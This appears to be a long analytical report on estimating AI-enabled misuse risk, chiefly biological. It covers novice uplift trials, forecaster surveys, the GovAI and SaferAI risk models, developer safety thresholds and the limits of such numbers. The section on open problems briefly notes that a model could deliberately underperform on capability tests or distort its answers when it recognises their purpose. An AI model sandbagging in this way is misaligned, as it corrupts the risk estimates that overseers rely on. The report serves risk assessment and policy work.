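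Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Success with internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
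| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated beginners. People who have done a procedure for years can easily forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI imply that it would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double the rate. The virologists may therefore have judged the models' usefulness no worse than anyone else.

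The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain. In most of Parry and colleagues' checks, the superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest away, but none of the differences they tested between one group and the others was statistically significant.

### What nine successes can show

With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect of AI precisely. The result is compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but not against a moderate one.

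Some other results suggest a modest benefit. In keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the people with models finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. These steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the early ones.

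The researchers also combined all five tasks in the trial and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.6. They designed this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they had registered in advance. But it uses far more of the data, and it suggests that a small benefit is more likely than none.

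The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for somebody acting alone, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It made the work harder in other ways, because they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. More training might have helped, although the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells.

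Four new leading models also came out during the trial, according to METR (2026), a research group whose member Luca Righetti helped lead it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR wants such trials about twice a year, to check whether people still interpret the results of quicker written tests correctly. Even at that pace, a company would usually release its next model before the results on the last one arrived.

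The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Those companies had an interest in a reassuring answer, but there was little room for that interest to affect the result, because Hong and colleagues registered the main comparison beforehand and kept the assessors unaware of who had used AI.

### Models of the same generation on a computer

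In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The longest took up to 13 hours. The paper reports that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87).

The 4.16 figure is a ratio of odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 1 to 4.6, or an 18% chance. This fits the paper's estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The beginners were therefore about three and a half times as likely to answer correctly, which is still a large improvement.

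On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 28% with AI models and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%. Beginners with models beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favours the beginners, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so beginners often failed to ask for the best answer or to recognise it.

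AI did not help in one set of tasks, where everyone received the scientific paper that contained the key method. People with models scored 53% and people without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who had the paper didn't need help finding the right information. This is plausible, but the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

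The study has other weaknesses. Ten people answered most of the written questions, and participants knew whether they had access to AI. Still, the effect is so large and appears in so many tasks that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

### How both results can hold

Even with language models, the beginners gave wrong answers more than four times out of five. A laboratory project requires many correct decisions in a row, so a person can get much better at each decision and still rarely finish. Suppose a project has three parts, and AI doubles the chance of choosing the right plan for each part from 30% to 60%. If beginners succeed in carrying out a correct plan half the time, their chance of finishing the project rises from 0.3% to 2.7%. That is an eightfold increase, but among 77 people it means about two successes instead of none.

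Beginners also had trouble telling good advice from bad, and may spend a week acting on a wrong suggestion that an expert might have caught. In the laboratory trial, people with language models found them less helpful by the eighth week than in the second, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

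The same gap may explain why experts underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Experts who think troubleshooting questions require practical experience will expect language models to get them wrong for years. Once a model gets them right, these experts will expect it to pass that experience on to beginners. But the models could learn the answers from text, which didn't spare beginners from having to learn to use their hands. This explanation is a guess, because the two surveys mostly had different respondents. Hong and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation, which is that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects researchers will find in social science experiments.

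### How forecasts moved after the trial

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked again about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 people who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

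These changes are small compared with the original disagreement. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range was noticeably narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so the trial may not explain all of the narrowing.

A small change was reasonable because the trial tested only one way in which AI could add to the risk. The definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and some attackers would already have the skills that the beginners lacked. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial gave different results. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of people with models finished the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers roughly fit a risk of 0.2% that does not depend on beginners, plus 0.02 percentage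 points for each 1% of beginners who succeed with AI. On that reading, beginners with AI would account for most of the risk only if more than about 10% of them could finish the tasks.

The median forecast for a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models was a 7% success rate with AI, rising to 11% in 2030. The forecasters may have overcorrected after expecting too much of AI the first time.

### Evidence from later in 2026

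A reanalysis of the trial gives some reason to think so. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. To begin one core task, participants had to decide which materials to combine and how, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as choosing correctly. Since only 12 went on to complete the task, poor laboratory skills looked like the main obstacle.

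But many of the 56 had ordered several sets of materials, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Those 31 could not have succeeded, however skilled they were in the laboratory. Of the 29 who made the right choices, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 failed.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. More than half of those who chose well still failed, so a lack of practical skill was also an obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit.

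Robots might reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine DNA procedure, and the instructions worked in all three attempts. The model's first drafts contained errors, but it corrected them using the robot software's error messages. This was only three attempts at one procedure, and somebody still had to own and prepare the robot. In *Risky Business*, NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects automation to matter more as companies run experiments for remote customers, who would not need years of training. NTI also wants these systems to have their own safeguards, since there may be no one present to notice a suspicious experiment.

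Companies have also begun to disclose suspicious use. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Céline Gounder, a physician and journalist, is very worried by the cases and points out that no law required Anthropic to act. The disclosure is evidence that trained people ask for such help. It does not show that Claude's help made an attack more likely, or that any of the scientists intended one, since the same research can have a peaceful purpose. A company can also monitor only its own users, and nobody can monitor the use of a model that people have downloaded.

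MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider present safeguards sufficient. In the computer-based study, however, about 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. That figure is worrying, but most participants were answering test questions, which a safeguard may rightly treat as harmless, and the models dated from 2025.

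### Beginners or trained people

Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes experts more efficient. SecureBio's scientists worry about beginners. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest kind of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on people's inexperience to prevent it. This continues the older dispute about tacit knowledge, and the trial partly supports each side. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but hardly anyone completed all three core tasks.

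Trained people can ask better questions and discard bad answers, so they may gain more from the same model. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 suggest improvements to a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, and the procedure's efficiency rose 79-fold. But the experiments used a harmless system in a professional laboratory, and a more efficient procedure does not necessarily let anyone do something new. Anthropic's 2026 tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model address misuse more directly. Biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario and scored 0.64 on average with the model, compared with 0.37 with only the internet. The assessors considered none of the plans fully workable, and nobody tried one in a laboratory.

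The evidence so far suggests that a trained person gains more from AI than an untrained one, but the results being compared come from different tasks and models. METR wants researchers to start designing trials with teams of experts. These would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is to discover something new.

Even a clear answer would not show which group adds more risk, because there are many more beginners. Imagine 990 beginners who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and ten trained people who each have a 1 in 100 chance. Each group accounts for about 0.1 expected attacks. If AI doubles the trained people's chances, it adds 0.1 expected attacks. If it multiplies the beginners' chances by five, it adds about 0.4, although each beginner is still far less dangerous than each trained person. If AI helps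 only the trained people, all the added risk comes from those ten, and background checks at laboratories may do more good than filters meant to stop beginners.

### Language models or biological tools

Some AI systems are trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, instead of mainly on text. Scientists use these tools to predict how molecules will behave or to design new ones. Two American reports from 2025 seem to disagree about whether these tools or language models are the greater concern.

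The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* focused on biological tools. Its committee concluded that these tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins, but not a new virus from scratch, and that there was too little data to train a tool that could. It stressed that somebody would still have to make the design in a laboratory. In RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that language models already increased the danger, because they could guide a person through work that scientists had published. They thought companies' safety assessments relied too much on the assumption that tacit knowledge is a barrier.

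The reports mostly answer different questions, so both could be right. A biological tool could help an expert design something that does not exist in nature, while a language model could help someone with less training copy something that already exists there. The trial suggests that Brent and McKelvey overestimated how reliably 2025 models could guide a beginner. The National Academies' conclusion is also dated, because later in 2025 researchers used a biological tool to design working viruses, although these were variations on a known virus and infect only bacteria.

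The distinction is also becoming less useful, because language models can operate the tools. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that language models could manage the first steps, which might let people with less expertise use the tools. They recommend testing next whether the models can complete a design.

The distinction between language models and biological tools still matters for safeguards. The large companies that run language models can filter requests and close accounts. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the most capable tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open for anyone to copy. If a government regulated only language models, it would leave these tools untouched, but restricting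 the tools would also hinder the medical researchers who use them.

### Which weapons deserve most attention

The largest recent survey of AI experts does not show how they would rank chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse against one another, because one of its 24 risks combined all four with explosives, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. On average, the experts gave this combined category a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. More experts named it among their three greatest concerns than any other risk.

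The 21% is much higher than the 0.3% a year that biologists and forecasters gave for a human-caused epidemic, which comes to about 1.5% over five years. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, even if nobody died. Neither of the dirty bombs that Sandia modelled would count, because both would do much less damage. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which are often higher than the medians that the epidemic surveys report. The Delphi experts may also have been reluctant to give low numbers, since they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions.

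The leading developers have had to make more specific choices. Each has published a framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it may have those abilities. The table shows where the developers stood at the start of 2026.

| Developer | Hazards its framework tracked | First model with extra safeguards for these hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Claude Opus 4 |
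| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | ChatGPT Agent |

OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research and sets no threshold for them. The three companies' practices differ less than their lists do. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google DeepMind's model triggered an early warning specifically for chemical and biological risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards without firm evidence that a model had crossed the threshold, because they could not rule it out.

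People who rank risks by the worst case put biology first, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond where it starts. Past attacks give more reason to worry about chemical weapons, because chemical plots have been more common than biological ones and have hurt more people. AI could also make chemical attacks more likely. In an experiment described in MIT Technology Review, researchers reversed the aim of a drug-discovery system, and it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These were computer designs that someone would still have had to make. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. That is hard to justify if moderately deadly attacks matter as well as pandemics.

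The case for putting radiological and nuclear weapons last is that advice cannot replace radioactive or nuclear material. A dirty bomb requires little expertise, so AI adds little for someone who already has a radioactive source, and it cannot do much for someone who lacks one. A nuclear weapon requires a great deal of expertise, but governments guard the material closely. OpenAI's choice is therefore defensible as long as that security holds. If a group obtained enough material, its members' lack of expertise would become the main obstacle, and AI might then help them more than it would help a group with no material.

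## Assessing AI-enabled misuse step by step

An assessor of AI-enabled misuse can avoid many of the older fields' mistakes by making nine choices in order and writing each one down. This procedure shows where an estimate lacks evidence, though it cannot supply that evidence. For example, GovAI calculated that certain AI abilities would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The expected death toll depends most on how many people would try to cause an epidemic and how many people an epidemic would kill, and there is hardly any evidence about how many would try.

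### Nine choices

1. Decide which harms to count, and whether the total is for one event or for a year. NRC and GAO disagreed about dirty bombs largely because only GAO counted evacuation deaths and economic losses. If the total is close to zero for an event that would empty part of a city, the definition is probably too narrow.
2. Describe each scenario so that every expert pictures the same event. To the ammonia teams, "catastrophic rupture" could mean a damaged roof or the loss of the whole tank. For AI misuse, the description should state who the attacker is, which AI system they have, what they would use without it and how much harm counts. If the estimates fall into separate clusters, the experts may have read the question differently.
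3. Label every input as measured, borrowed from another field or judged. Fouchier's very low estimate depended mainly on assumptions and judgment. Taking out the judged inputs shows how much of a result depends on them.
4. Look for anything that links the steps. Safeguards that share a sensor fail together, and one AI system may help an attacker with every step. If it raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 17%. A tiny probability that comes from multiplying many ordinary ones is a common sign that the assessor has missed a link.
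5. Let attackers respond. The 2006 bioterrorism assessment could not show an attacker switching to a less guarded target. Someone whom one AI company blocks may turn to another company's model, or to one that anybody can download. An assessment has this fault if it counts every attempt a safeguard blocks as an attack prevented.
6. Choose experts who are likely to disagree. In the earthquake studies, one specialist's unusual model greatly raised an average. A panel on AI misuse needs people who know laboratories, terrorist groups and AI systems, including some who think the risk is small. Close agreement means little if the experts share an employer or have all read the same draft.
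7. Publish the spread as well as the average. Depending on the method, the average of the same answers can change by a factor of more than 30. If leaving out one expert would change the decision, whoever makes it should know.
8. Choose the decision rule before seeing the results, and publish it. In France, negotiations without explicit criteria once gave similar plants quite different safety zones. When people agree on the estimates but recommend different actions, they are usually applying different rules.
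9. Set a date for revising the estimate, and name the events that would bring it forward. Rasmussen's team warned against using its reactor results for longer than five to ten years. An estimate of AI misuse is already out of date if its evidence comes from models that most people have stopped using.

### GovAI's estimate, input by input

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published its estimate in 2025. Luca Righetti, who wrote it, also helped lead that year's laboratory trial. The estimate covers one person or a very small group making and releasing a virus that kills at least 10,000 people. It leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person.

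In the AI scenario, a trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The 2025 laboratory trial found no such improvement, so the scenario describes a system more capable than the models of that time.

The calculation multiplies four inputs for each of three groups. Where the table shows two values, the second is with AI.

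| Input | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Resulting attacks per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

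The attacks add up to about 8 per 1,000 years without AI and 57 with it. GovAI assumes that one attack in five would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. Its computer simulations gave similar figures of 0.15% and 1.05%.

The third input shows why wording matters. Some of GovAI's tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. Anyone who followed the label would calculate 2.7% with AI instead of 1.1%.

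The added deaths come to about 12,000 a year. Dividing them by the added probability gives the average toll of an epidemic:

12,000 ÷ (0.010 − 0.0015) = about 1.4 million deaths

But GovAI states a toll of 2.5 million deaths, which would give about 21,000 added deaths a year. This probably differs from the published figure because 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics raise, while the published deaths per year are the median of many simulations. The average is the right measure of expected harm. A rough fit to the published range suggests that the average with AI is about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths a year instead of 14,000.

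### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the 14,000 deaths a year with AI and changes one input at a time. The ranges come from GovAI, which expects them to contain the true value 90% of the time. The first row combines three inputs because GovAI gives a single range for them in the AI scenario.

| Input | Low to high | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 206,000 to 4.87 million | 2,900 to 70,000 |
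| Share who try each year | a tenth of the central rate to ten times that rate | 1,400 to 140,000 |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 7,000 to 28,000 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 1,000 to 100,000 |

The share who try is the most important input for the probability of an epidemic. For the number of deaths, the toll of an epidemic matters just as much, since either input can change the result by a factor of 100. But the share who try is harder to estimate, because there are historical records of many epidemics and none of people who would have made a virus if they could.

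GovAI therefore estimated willingness from comparisons. For science graduates, past biological plots suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people per year, and plots to kill American presidents suggested about 0.1. GovAI chose 0.03, which is midway between them in ratio terms. The second figure appears to be a mistake, because it uses 32 plots per 400 million person-years, but Americans have lived almost 20 billion person-years since 1945, which would give about 0.002. The midpoint would then be roughly 0.004, seven times lower. GovAI also considered surveys and extremist beliefs, so the correct rate need not fall that far, but one questionable comparison can change the estimate substantially.

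Much of the increase also comes from assumptions that the imagined trial would not test. If AI raised only science graduates' success rate, from 1% to 11%, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise by a third as much, to about 0.47%. The rest of the increase assumes that AI also helps the other two groups and doubles the share of non-biologists who try. Without that doubling, the yearly chance would be about 0.7%. The factor of two is a guess, though more people may well try something once it becomes easier.

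In GovAI's simulations, raising only graduates' success rate to 10% led to fewer than 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their willingness to one per million led to fewer than 33,000. Raising both led to more than 100,000. An assessor who tests one input at a time would miss most of those deaths.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate. They included Kathleen Vogel, who thinks assessments neglect tacit knowledge, and Rocco Casagrande, whose firm assessed the influenza research. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year and 2,000 deaths without AI, and 0.6% a year and 8,000 deaths with it. With AI, the group's estimates ranged from 0.1% to 3.3% and from 550 deaths to 250,000. Some reviewers disagreed so strongly about an input that their ranges did not overlap. All the reviewers had read GovAI's reasoning before they answered, so the similarity between their medians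 and GovAI's figures is only weak evidence that those figures are right.

### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a research group, published a more general method in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
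3. Estimate these values without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each level of ability would change the values.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the risk each time.

In the fifth step, experts imagine that a certain test task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably do, and estimate an attacker's chance of success with that system. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a company releases a new model, the assessor can use its test score to look up the matching estimate without consulting the experts again. This helps when models change every few months, but it stops working once models can do every task in the test.

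In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For seven of them, they estimated higher damage with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, so the study is mainly evidence that the method is feasible.

The method has two gaps familiar from the older fields. It does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks may attract more people. In GovAI's estimate, such a link accounts for almost half of the added risk. SaferAI also sets the chance of success by any route outside its model to zero, which omits the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick wanted on every list of scenarios.

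### Language models as stand-in experts

SaferAI also tried replacing human experts with language models, because suitable people are scarce. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, followed by a discussion and a second round. Murray and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and had it produce estimates for all nine scenarios.

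The researchers could compare the model's estimates with those of human experts on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and in some cases the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

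Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. The human experts also made mistakes, and one of them gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it. But the five profiles of one model learned from the same data, so they can't be treated as five independent experts. Murray and colleagues found that the profiles' answers varied less than the people's did, so an average of the profiles' answers can look more certain than it should.

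Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, point out that it is circular to have AI systems estimate the danger of AI systems. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and distort its answers. Cooke's test questions could show whether a model is well calibrated, if the answers were not in its training data. Until someone has run such tests for misuse, language models are more useful for finding missing scenarios and inconsistent answers than for supplying the final numbers.

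### Problems still open in 2026

The hardest problem Jackson and colleagues describe, after a workshop with 22 experts, is that nobody can check these estimates against outcomes. If the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic is either 0.15% or 1.0%, about 80 years would have to pass without one before the evidence favoured the lower figure by two to one.

Some participants doubted that more detailed models would help, because a model with many poorly supported inputs can give a false sense of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several simple models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most, which may be all a decision requires. The ammonia teams likewise agreed more on how to rank accidents than on how often they would happen. Matching results are weaker evidence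 when the models share an assumption, and most existing models share several.

One of these is that tests reveal what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues warn that if testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate that uses the scores will be too low. The test is then a shared point of failure, like the storage tank's sensor, and adding more scenarios does not help.

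Most risk models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Because assessors can analyse only a few scenarios, the total risk they estimate may be a lower bound. Such an estimate is good enough for comparing safeguards, but not for declaring a system safe.

### Common thresholds

Each AI company has its own wording for the abilities that trigger its safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds, though companies could still set stricter ones. For misuse, it starts from the expected harm that AI adds in a year. This is the number of attempts with AI, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success, minus the same product without AI.

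Two models released in April 2026 show why this is needed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI introduced the safeguards its framework required. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks at the time. The proposal would require any company to introduce safeguards if its model completed the attack even once.

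That test is simple to check, but the harm calculation behind it is much weaker. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to such a model would add about $68 billion of damage a year, but most of their inputs are their own assumptions. They compare this total with a California law that defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They acknowledge that a yearly total from many small frauds is a different quantity from the damage in one incident.

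Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a common minimum threshold for biology. The companies' lower thresholds use similar words, but no single test is widely accepted, still difficult for the best models and relevant to every stage of an attack. Anterola and colleagues propose that, once experts have supplied the missing estimates, safeguards should start when at least a tenth of simulations show AI doubling the chance of success. The rule is cautious, and it usefully specifies how much doubt is enough to act on.

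A limit on absolute risk also has to state which part of an estimate's range it applies to. Suppose a government allowed no more than a 2% yearly chance of an epidemic from this kind of misuse. GovAI's central estimate of about 1% would meet that limit, but the top of its range, almost 13%, would not. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) expect such estimates to give a broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend a safety margin and "good, not perfect" thresholds. This is reasonable as long as whoever sets the margin states its size, because a hidden margin makes the estimate look higher than it is.

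### How far the older fields transfer

A pump's failure rate stays roughly the same for years, whereas an AI system's abilities can change within months. Old failure rates therefore have no useful counterpart in AI, but estimates can be organised in the same way. GovAI's calculation gives the increase in risk if a trial finds a certain improvement. This conditional estimate can remain useful as models change, although someone still has to run the trial.

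Misuse also leaves little public record, though this varies by field. Americans reported 859,532 internet crimes to the FBI in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion, so researchers can compare forecasts of cybercrime with later figures, which they cannot do for engineered epidemics. Even for cybercrime, it is hard to say what caused a change, because AI and the defences against it improve together. Testing for shared causes requires no record of disasters and works equally well in both fields. Reactor engineers check their estimates against operating experience, but this is possible only for parts of a biological attack, such as how often beginners finish a laboratory task.

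Some of the most relevant evidence is secret. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told GovAI that the true rate was more than ten a year. If they are right, the public count is too low by a factor of 30, and estimates of the share of people willing to attempt an epidemic could be too low as well. Labelling each input still helps, because officials can replace a public number with a classified one and recalculate. GovAI put its model online so that anyone can change the inputs. Independent review also remains possible if some reviewers have security clearances.

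Many assessors work for the companies whose products they assess. Nuclear utilities similarly made their own earthquake estimates, which were generally lower than the regulator's, and Fouchier defended research in his own laboratory. AI companies have more control over the evidence, because they decide who may test an unreleased model and which results to publish. The Lewis review could examine the Reactor Safety Study in detail because the study's methods and data were available, but Anterola and colleagues note that outsiders cannot independently repeat Anthropic's trials with expert biologists. Choosing varied experts will not correct this if they all depend on the company for evidence, so outside assessors need access to the models. Outside assessors have interests too, since an organisation that studies AI risk may attract more support when the risk looks large.

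### Are such numbers falsely precise?

Critics can fairly object that "1.0% a year" sounds like a measurement. GovAI's range for it is 0.15% to 12.75%, a factor of 85, and does not cover mistakes in the structure of the model. People also remember the number and forget the range, as they did when the Reactor Safety Study compared reactors with meteors.

The usual reply is that decisions imply estimates even when nobody states them. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the added risk in GovAI's scenario, and a company declines to pay for it. If each death is valued at $8.75 million, as in GovAI's estimate, the company is acting as if AI added fewer than 23 expected deaths a year. With 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, that means an added chance of less than 1 in 60,000 a year, about 500 times lower than GovAI's figure. The company may have good reasons to believe that,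 or to doubt that the safeguard would work, but others can examine those reasons only if it states them.

Using words instead of numbers would not remove the problem, since two of the ammonia teams used "probable" and "very improbable" for overlapping frequencies. But this shows only that some estimate is unavoidable. A bad number can still do more damage than admitting "we don't know", especially if a regulator builds a precise limit around it. GovAI's estimate is precise enough to justify a $100 million safeguard that would halve the added risk. Even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the safeguard would prevent about 60 expected deaths a year, worth roughly $500 million. But the estimate is too imprecise for a regulator to determine whether a model is above or below a 1% limit.
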